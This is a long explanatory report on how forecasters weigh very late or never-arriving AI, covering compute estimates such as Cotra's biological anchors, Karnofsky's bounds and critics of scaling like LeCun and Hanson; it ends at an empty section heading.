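# Very long AI timelines: how forecasters weigh them and what they mean for estimates of the compute AI needs

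## What AI timelines, long tails and compute bounds are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will pass some threshold of capability. Forecasters choose different thresholds, so a date means little without the definition behind it. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Individual writers adapt these definitions. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defined TAI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), uses as his threshold AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad.

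### A timeline is a distribution

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which AI might arrive, and it may include some probability that AI never arrives. Most published timelines peak fairly early and then decline slowly, because AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. The long tail is the probability that AI arrives many decades or centuries from now, or never.

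People usually quote one number from the distribution, and a lot depends on which one. The mode is the most probable date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival as likely as not. Here are three invented forecasts, in per cent, with the probability spread evenly inside each decade:

| Forecast | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060s | 2070s–2090s | Not before 2100, or never | Most likely decade | Median |
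|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 2030s | 2047 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 2030s | 2047 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 29 | 4 | 2060s | 2064 |

A and B have the same mode and median, but B gives almost nine times as much probability to a wait beyond this century. C looks more cautious because its median is seventeen years later, but its tail is no larger than A's. The median doesn't measure the tail. B's median would stay at 2047 even if its last 35 percentage points of probability moved from the year 2100 to the year 3000. An average date is worse, because any probability on "never" makes it infinite.

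The phrase "long timelines" is also confusing because its meaning has changed. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that it once meant there was no sign of AGI coming within thirty years, and perhaps not this century, whereas many people with "long" timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Someone can have long timelines in the newer sense and still put very little probability on much later dates.

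The same forecast can also take the form of a hazard rate, the probability that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The chance that AI has still not arrived after *n* years is the product of the yearly chances of non-arrival, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. A constant hazard of 5% a year from 2027 gives a median of 2040 and about a 2% chance of a wait beyond 2100. If the hazard instead stays at 5% for fifteen years and then drops to 0.2%, a crude model of a field that has run out of ideas, the median is still 2040, but the chance of no arrival by 2100 rises to 41%. In that case, if AI has not arrived by the start of 2042, there is an even chance that it will take at least another three and a half centuries. AI still arrives eventually under this forecast. "Never" has a positive probability only if the hazard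 keeps shrinking fast enough that the sum of all future yearly rates is finite.

### Counting computation

Forecasters who want something firmer than intuition often count computation. To train a modern AI system, developers repeatedly run data through it, compare its output with the output they wanted, and adjust the numbers inside it to reduce the error. These steps consist of simple arithmetic. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a hundred thousand such chips would need about two months.

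Totals like these are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). That is a rise of a little over three OOMs in five years. Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

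Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) has since given a larger figure, nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The article doesn't name who made the estimate, though its figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 match Epoch AI's. Outsiders have to estimate because the big companies do not disclose the details of their training runs. Epoch grades its entries as confident, likely or speculative, meaning they might be off by a factor of three, ten or thirty respectively, in either direction. A factor of thirty, about one and a half orders of magnitude, is a serious error when comparing two rival models but a minor one over a gap of ten or more orders of magnitude.

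Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If current methods need a tenth of the operations that 2020 methods needed for the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 in 2020 terms. Ajeya Cotra used this measure in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which estimates the compute needed for TAI by comparison with brains and evolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she estimated how much compute TAI would take with 2020 algorithms and architectures, then counted later algorithmic progress towards that total. She based the pace of that progress on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and the late 2010s.

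The largest training run therefore need not produce the best model. In December 2026, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to a reply in the same thread, some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. If this second-hand report is right, a developer can stay at or near the frontier with a fifth of Grok 4's computation or less.

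Effective compute has a limitation that matters for very long timelines. Researchers measure algorithmic gains on tasks that older algorithms could already do given enough compute. If 2020 methods could never have done a certain task at any scale, there is no conversion rate, so "the compute that this would take with 2020 algorithms" does not refer to any number.

### Three claims that people run together

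Showing that 10^32 FLOP would be enough for TAI would establish a compute bound, meaning that the true requirement is no larger and may be much smaller. Estimating a date also requires a claim about supply, namely that 10^32 FLOP will be available to a single project by some year. Starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, supply would reach the same bound in under eight years if it grew fivefold a year, about eighteen years if it doubled every year, and 128 years if it grew 10% a year.

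Cotra based her supply claim on the falling price of computation, rising willingness to spend on it, and better algorithms. More recent figures on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page show that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months and the record for a single data centre doubles every seven. Both figures measure existing hardware, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and any one training run uses a fraction of that.

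Someone also has to run the computation and know what to run. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) lists further needs, including researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest, a way to set up the training so that the system gets a huge number of tries at the task that matters. The claim that AI will arrive by year X therefore depends on whether the compute is enough, whether it will be available by then, and whether a project will use it properly. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the argument supports about a 50% chance of arrival by year X. The overall probability can still be higher, since AI might arrive by a route that needs less compute.

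Cotra projects that by 2100 it will be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. Karnofsky took this projection seriously but put the probability of TAI by 2100 at two in three, leaving the remaining third for whatever the projection omits or gets wrong. He uses "bounding" timelines to mean giving a date by which he would be surprised if TAI had not arrived, which is weaker than proving that it will arrive by then. Cotra was not certain that this much compute would be enough either. Epoch AI notes that she reserved 10% for the possibility that all of her anchors, including evolution, were significantly too low. This 10% is a residual probability, the share a forecaster reserves for the case where none of their hypotheses is right.

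Fast AI progress does not refute an upper bound on the compute AI needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes that even 2043, the median from a 2023 revision of Cotra's model, now feels late. This is a fair criticism of the model's central estimate, but a forecaster could think the median far too late and still accept that the largest amount of compute in the model would be enough.

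### Why AI might come very late

A technical stall is a long period in which deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's leading systems, stops bringing AI closer to the threshold. This can happen even when chips are plentiful and investors are willing. Karnofsky gives two ways it could happen. The training data and environments for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get, or some tasks might not be learnable even through large amounts of trial and error.

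Economic or physical limits on inputs are a different problem, because the methods work but developers cannot get enough of the inputs. Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, which cannot go on indefinitely. Time is also an input, and according to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because at some point a developer does better to start later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stop getting longer, overall growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

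AI could also be late because governments or companies halt its development. In that case, AI may be within reach throughout the halt, and the hazard rate could jump back up in the year it ends. Finally, civilisation could collapse, for instance through a war or a pandemic, and lose its chip factories and the people who know how to run them.

Forecasts do not always make clear which of these they include. Epoch AI points out that Cotra's model leaves out outside events that could hamper development. One person's 20% for "not by 2100" may therefore reflect mostly technical doubt, while another's reflects mostly the risk of war and regulation, and different evidence would change each estimate. A compute bound responds directly to the possibility of a technical stall, because the argument is that even very wasteful methods would succeed with enough computation. If inputs are limited, the bound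 helps only by establishing how much is needed, and it does not address a ban or a war. The rest of this report therefore focuses mainly on a technical stall.

The positions differ on whether a number as large as 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, matters to anyone who does not already expect a very long wait. Suppose that A and B, the forecasters in the invented example, both learn for certain that TAI will arrive before 2100. A's median moves one year earlier, from 2047 to 2046, while B's moves eight years earlier, to 2039. A distant limit on dates therefore makes a real difference only to a forecaster with a heavy tail. But 10^41 FLOP is an amount of compute, about fourteen orders of magnitude above the largest known training run, and does not by itself limit dates. To get a date from it, B has to believe that computing power would keep growing through the same stall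 that accounts for those 35 points. Those who think the number is important hold that it would, or at least that it might. Their critics think that a stall long enough to make the number relevant would probably also stop anyone from reaching that much compute.

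## The view that evolution's computation sets an outer limit

Some people treat evolution's computation as an outer limit on the compute AI needs because natural selection produced human intelligence without planning or any understanding of how brains work. They argue that engineers who can perform as much computation as evolution did should be able to produce something comparable. Engineers would probably need far less, because they can choose what to search for and change the search when it goes badly.

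This view is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing what intelligence consists of. Karnofsky, who in 2021 was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder behind Cotra's report, used it to answer the possible objection that human brains reason in ways no system built with today's methods can match. He wrote that whatever is unique about brains should turn up again if one could "essentially re-run the whole history of natural selection". He considers evolution's total computation a very conservative estimate of what AI needs, since machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. The argument depends on the assumptions that the animals' surroundings would take little computation to simulate and that evolution on Earth was not an extremely unlikely success.

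### Where the figure of 10^41 comes from

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in animal nervous systems at any one moment.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

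For the rate of computation she took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she used 10^21. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The rest is multiplication:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^25 FLOP/s

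10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate is based on worms because small animals account for most of the computation over the whole period. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per human brain, the seven billion people alive when she wrote performed 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there have been billions of humans only very recently, whereas tiny animals have probably been about as numerous throughout.

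None of these inputs is precise. Uncertainty about the number of nematodes alone gives a range of 10^40 to 10^42 for the answer. Cotra said that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her others. Raising the estimate tenfold would delay the date when the largest training runs reach it by less than a year and a half if they grow fivefold a year, but by 24 years if they grow 10% a year.

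To use the figure in a forecast, Cotra had to turn it into a probability distribution over the compute that TAI would require. She kept the median at about 10^41 FLOP and gave the distribution a wide spread, with a longer tail towards smaller amounts than towards larger ones. If evolution's total is enough, engineers might well manage with less, and it is hard to say how much less.

She thought engineers could save computation by using smaller populations and better tests. Natural populations were probably far larger than necessary, because the number of worms in the soil depends on how many the soil can support, and nothing ever adjusted that number to save computation. Survival is also a noisy test of a brain. An animal with slightly better learning abilities can still starve in a drought, and selection then loses the improvement. Engineers could test directly for the ability they want.

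Given those savings, Cotra considered moving the whole distribution down by several orders of magnitude. She didn't, partly because 10^41 might be an undercount. For early animals with hardly any neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She also expected some machine learning researchers to argue that TAI needs substantially more computation than evolution used. She disagreed with them but thought the hypothesis should leave room for their view. About half of the distribution therefore lies above 10^41, so that number is not a ceiling even within her own model.

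### The other hypotheses and their weights

Evolution is one of six reference points in the report. Three of the others concern a neural network somewhat larger than a human brain. Cotra estimated the compute to train such a network as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would take in during one second. She centred it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, with a central value of 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of pieces of training data, where K is a constant and α is about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

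H, the horizon length, is how much experience the network must go through before it's clear whether a change to it was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to master new skills over months might get useful feedback only after months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She split its range, from one second to 32 years, into three parts, each with its own hypothesis.

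Her full list, with the compute each hypothesis implies for 2020 methods, is as follows:

| Hypothesis | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, plus a large margin | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
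| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% | 100% |

Epoch AI's guide to the report swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon networks, so readers may come across both versions.

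The lifetime hypothesis gets a low weight because some company would probably have built TAI already if it needed only a little more compute than AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly a million dollars. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and less than 5% in the evolution distribution.

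Cotra first judged that there was a 90% chance that the amount of compute evolution used, or less, would be enough. She then put 80% on the long-horizon network, which she regards as a default view that errs on the cautious side, or on something that needs less compute. The 10 points in between went to the evolution hypothesis, which made it a minor part of her forecast. She could see how someone might say a third instead of 80%. If that person still accepted the argument from evolution, the evolution hypothesis would get 57 points and dominate the forecast.

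Suppose developers reach the amounts of compute in the long-horizon distribution and still have no transformative model. That would rule out the hypotheses that account for the first 80% of Cotra's weights, leaving 10% for evolution and 10% for "more than any of these". A forecaster who started with her weights would then think an evolution-sized amount as likely to fail as to work. The 90% is an assessment made from 2020, and most of it comes from the chance that AI will need much less compute than evolution used. It overstates how confident a forecaster could be in the evolution anchor after all the smaller amounts had failed.

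### Why Cotra kept 10% back

The final 10% is Cotra's residual probability. It assumes that researchers have all the data and training environments they need. Cotra also interpreted the hypotheses broadly, so a training run that used an amount of compute typical of the evolution hypothesis would count in that hypothesis's favour even if it did not resemble natural selection.

Her main reason for keeping the figure low was that machine learning had already done better than evolution on some of the same problems. Animals were under strong evolutionary pressure to recognise objects and control their bodies well, and researchers had made substantial progress on both with vastly less computation. The whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as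 the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

This is good evidence about skills that trained systems had already acquired by 2020. It is weaker evidence about abilities they had not clearly shown, such as learning new skills quickly, an important one that Cotra named. She thought it plausible that the models of the day were just too small for this, but a sceptic could fairly reply that whether larger models would learn quickly was the point in dispute.

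Cotra also argued from the size of the number. An evolution-scale run would have needed almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could afford in 2020, enough to train a model a hundred million times larger than existing ones on far more data than anyone thought necessary. Most experts who doubt machine learning are not thinking about a run that large, and Cotra doubted that even they could be confident it would fail. But it is also hard to be confident that an unprecedented experiment would succeed. Her argument therefore counts against a very high probability of failure, but gives little reason to prefer 10% to, say, 25%.

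Cotra more or less agreed. She said 25% could be defensible, but she did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. She added that she might be missing some relevant arguments.

She describes most clearly what a failure would look like when she discusses the long-horizon network. The estimates may be too small, perhaps because the brain is much more powerful than people think. Or training may keep settling on mediocre solutions, because there are astronomically many of them around every good one and researchers couldn't devise a way past them in a few years. More computation would eventually help with the first problem but might never help with the second.

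### From an amount of compute to a date

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, and used the answer to estimate when TAI would arrive. She said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that this was a proxy, not a claim that TAI would definitely look like one large trained model. For each year, the calculation compares the compute a developer could afford with the compute TAI would require, after allowing for better algorithms.

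This works for the six hypotheses because each has a distribution over amounts of compute, but the last 10% has none. Cotra drew a hump for that 10% to the right of the others on her chart of compute requirements, because the plotting software would otherwise have stretched the other six to fill the whole 100%. She warned that the hump is only a visual aid and that its location is "completely irrelevant", so its position is not an estimate of the FLOP required.

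When she converted compute into dates, she assumed that if TAI takes more compute than the evolution hypothesis allows, it will not arrive this century. The 10% therefore counts as "not before 2100", however chips, budgets or algorithms change. She called this assumption somewhat conservative, and it is, because someone might find a completely different method in eighty years. The assumption also means that her model doesn't estimate how long after 2100 TAI would arrive in those cases, if at all.

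According to Epoch AI, the finished model gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The residual accounts for 10 points of the remaining 22%. Another 5 or so come from the evolution hypothesis, which by Karnofsky's account gives about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. The other 7 or so come from hypotheses that require less compute, in cases where that compute is still unaffordable by 2100.

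If the residual rises to 25% and the other weights shrink in proportion, the probability of TAI by 2100 falls from 78% to 65%. If it rises to 50%, the probability falls to 43% and the median moves past 2100. The probability of a late arrival therefore depends heavily on the residual, which Cotra set by judgement, and is not determined by the 10^41 figure.

The evolution hypothesis reaches 50% by 2100 only if algorithms improve a great deal. AlphaStar's cost works out to about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's assumptions, the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it is a million times lower, which gives 10^23 FLOP per dollar. Spending on a single run can rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. A trillion dollars would then buy 10^35 FLOP, a million times less than evolution's total. Better algorithms have to make up most of the difference,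 and Cotra assumed that their efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses.

The claim that by 2100 a developer could afford as many computations as all animals in history performed therefore seems to hold only if they are measured in effective compute. This weakens the case against a long tail, because the argument from evolution is most convincing when someone performs the full 10^41 operations and the search needs to be no more efficient than natural selection. A developer with 10^35 operations would need a search a million times more efficient. That may well be possible, but it is a claim about future algorithms, and the forecasters who worry about a stall are the least likely to accept it. They may also doubt that the price of computation would keep falling for so long.

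Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the near term, because unforeseen bottlenecks would get in the way. She expected it to understate the chance in the long term, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods. She therefore thought her distribution put too much probability on late dates.

### Karnofsky's bounds

In his essay on bounding timelines, Karnofsky wrote that TAI would more likely come from narrow systems that prove useful first, attract money and data, and gradually take on wider tasks, until some combination could automate enough of science to be transformative. He does not expect anyone to build it the way the report describes, in a single enormous run where one model learns the hardest tasks by blind trial and error.

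He still finds the report useful because he treats the enormous run as a fallback. If cleverer routes fail, brute force would remain an option, and he takes his bounds from the dates at which it becomes affordable. Epoch AI similarly calls the date for training a single big model a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI.

He gave a probability for each of three dates, along with the range outside which he would have trouble seeing where someone was coming from:

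| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky's 50% figure for 2060 does not rely on evolution. Cotra projects that by then developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by that point. He would normally translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so momentous carry a burden of proof.

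One reason he gave for the 2100 figure is that the compute needed to re-create the work of natural selection comes within reach by then. Another is the length of time. Eighty years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote, and it leaves plenty of time to find new algorithms, collect data and work on whatever current systems can't learn.

Evolution may contribute little to his number. His probabilities imply an average hazard rate of about 1.8% a year from 2021 to 2060. If TAI has not arrived by then, they imply a one-in-three chance that it arrives by 2100, or about 1% a year. The rate thus falls by nearly half over the period in which evolution-scale compute is supposed to become affordable. A sensible explanation is that if TAI has not arrived by 2060, the problem has turned out to be hard, probably because of something other than compute. But a forecaster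 who thought that evolution's amount of compute would be enough for TAI should expect the rate to rise as that amount became affordable. Cotra's model is closer to that position. If TAI has not arrived by 2050, her figures imply a 58% chance that it arrives by 2100.

Karnofsky's bound is therefore soft. He puts a third of the probability after 2100, compared with 22% in Cotra's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole method of inferring dates from biology. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make, both about how developers will build TAI and about how compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. He still called the method the biggest input into his own timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

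That defence is fair, but a looser connection between compute and dates makes the method harder to refute and less able to rule out a late arrival.

### How Cotra's own forecast has moved

In 2020, Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 for her own estimate, to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

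An abstract of the update lists three main reasons for the change. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought it more likely that developers could train such systems on short-horizon tasks, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She also mentioned two considerations against it, possible regulation and the need for massive investment. Evolution is not among the reasons, which is unsurprising, because a forecast moves earlier when hypotheses that require less compute gain probability, and the evolution hypothesis requires the most. At most it played an indirect part, if some of the probability added to short horizons came from the hypotheses that require the most compute.

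The update brought her median forward by ten years, but she still put a 40% chance on TAI arriving after 2050 or never. Her numbers also imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year from 2036 to 2040 and only about 2% a year over the next decade. If TAI had not arrived by 2040, she would apparently have taken that as a sign that it was harder than she had thought.

Her more recent forecasts are about particular capabilities and much nearer dates. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of that year. She reviewed her January predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One was about the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By early March that forecast already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics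 journal in 2026. Some months later she decided that this prediction had also failed, although on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

She still makes predictions about 2050. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that by then the world will be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers. We can't infer from this what she thinks about the cases in which the world changes less by then.

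Cotra made these revisions in response to what AI systems had done and how cheaply developers might train them. Neither is direct evidence about whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough if every approach that needs less compute failed. Looking back on the report in February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that dates beyond the 2040s are now held mostly by people who expect the current approach to AI to eventually fail.

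## The view that deep learning could stall for decades or centuries

People who expect the current approach to AI to fail usually point to abilities that today's systems lack and that more computation may never provide. They say much less about how long the failure would last. The best-known critics seem to have years in mind, or give no date. Two calculations give very long waits or very low probabilities, but neither assumes that progress stalls.

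### Abilities that may need new ideas

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks this cannot produce human-level intelligence. The French magazine Alliancy (2026) quotes him calling LLMs "not a viable path" to it in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

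LeCun's main argument compares the amount of data in text with the amount a young child sees. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports his estimate that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces, of about three bytes each. That is roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through sight, having been awake for about 16,000 hours with an optic nerve that carries about two million bytes a second. LeCun concludes that systems trained on text alone will never reach human level, because they miss most of what children learn by watching the world.

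The comparison is suggestive, but equal numbers of bytes need not contain equal amounts of useful information, because what a child sees at one moment is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier. LeCun also gives a simpler piece of evidence in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026), which is that we still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do.

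None of this implies a long wait. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company has raised $1.03 billion, and LeCun hopes such systems might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". His only comment on timing was that it would not happen next year. World models are also neural networks, so LeCun could be right about LLMs even if deep learning doesn't stall.

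The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* cites OpenAI's chief executive in support. Altman had said he would bet that another architecture remains to be found that improves on the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus notes that Altman did not claim to have found it. But Altman also suggested using AI to help look for it, which hardly sounds as if he expects a long wait. In an earlier exchange, Marcus answered the title question of his *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so", an answer that gives no date for the shift.

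Yarrow Bouchard makes a more detailed case in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), arguing that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little data. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar shows how far AI was from this. It began by imitating recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even someone who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspect that the win rate of AlphaStar, which was no longer learning by then, levelled off because the few opponents at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

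LLMs have a similar limitation. Training sets a model's parameters, and the developer then freezes them. A deployed model can use the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time, but that text doesn't change the parameters. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. A new employee relies on it when spending six months picking up how a firm works. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists the lack of a lasting memory among the limitations of LLMs.

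Developers try to compensate with more training data, but Bouchard objects that for many skills the data don't exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, important negotiations happen in private, and there may be no videos of anyone using an obscure piece of factory equipment. If a person needs ten examples to learn a task, a system that needs 2,500 times as many needs 25,000, and the task may change before anyone collects them. Video is plentiful, but Bouchard argues that researchers have yet to find a way for models to learn from it as well as they learn from text, and that scaling will not produce one.

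Bouchard also argued that LLMs generalise very weakly, since none had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That evidence is out of date, because OpenAI has since released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Still, developers can generate mathematics problems and check the answers with very little effort. The argument about scarce data is more convincing for management or psychotherapy, where feedback is slow and nobody can repeat the same situation a million times.

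Bouchard gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032, but is much less definite about later dates. The necessary knowledge might come soon, or it might take "much longer than 100 years. Who knows?" But the reasons for doubting that AGI will arrive in the next few years are almost no help in deciding how to divide the probability between 2050 and 2300. The missing part may also be small. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, one commenter expected AGI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". If so, continual learning might require adding to current systems rather than replacing them.

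### Centuries from twenty years of slow progress

The best-known estimate that runs to centuries comes from an informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his old field, probabilistic reasoning, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, and he saw no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the same question to other experts with long experience in their subfields. He had them judge each subfield as it was defined twenty years earlier, because it's easy in hindsight to redefine a field around whatever went well.

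If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, of which 20/*f* − 20 remain. An answer of 5% leaves 380 years and an answer of 10% leaves 180. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020, which matches an answer of 5% given in 2012. Bergal's 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* gave the result as 300 to 400 years. Hanson himself gave a looser estimate of at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

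The calculation describes slow, steady progress and not a stall. A stall would add to the wait. The result is also very sensitive to small differences between answers, which varied enormously:

| Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that humans can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
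| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* describes the survey as small and informal, and about fifteen people answered. The assumption that progress continues at a constant speed is a bigger problem than the sample. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but its speed doubled every ten. If the doubling continued, the field would cover the rest in about 39 more years, instead of the 380 implied by constant speed. None of the answers dated 2012 or 2013 mentions acceleration. Four people reported it between 2014 and 2016, as deep learning was spreading, and three of them said it had begun only in the previous few years.

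A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 gave a very different result. From 107 answers, AI Impacts calculates a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while answers from those with at least twenty implied 142, though there were only eight of them. Two-thirds of all respondents said progress was accelerating. Bergal thinks the surveys can be reconciled if AI progressed slowly for a long time and then boomed recently, since researchers with twenty years of experience would have averaged over both periods, while newcomers would mostly have seen the boom.

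Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed a similar conflict. Researchers who gave a date for human-level AI typically put it thirty or forty years away, but their colleagues' estimates of progress implied a much longer wait. As one explanation, she suggested that the small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

Recent chatbots provide a test of Hanson's two estimates of progress toward human-level language, which were 20% in 2013 and 10% in 2016. At constant speed, these put human-level performance in about 2093 and 2196. One of the most impressive systems he saw in 2012 wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges considered only 27% of the sentences true. Few people who have used a recent chatbot would put human-level language 170 years away. Robotics is more plausibly on the slow path that his respondents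 described. It matters a great deal if the threshold is AI that can do almost every job, but much less if the threshold is AI that can do most scientific research.

### Ten steps to less than one per cent

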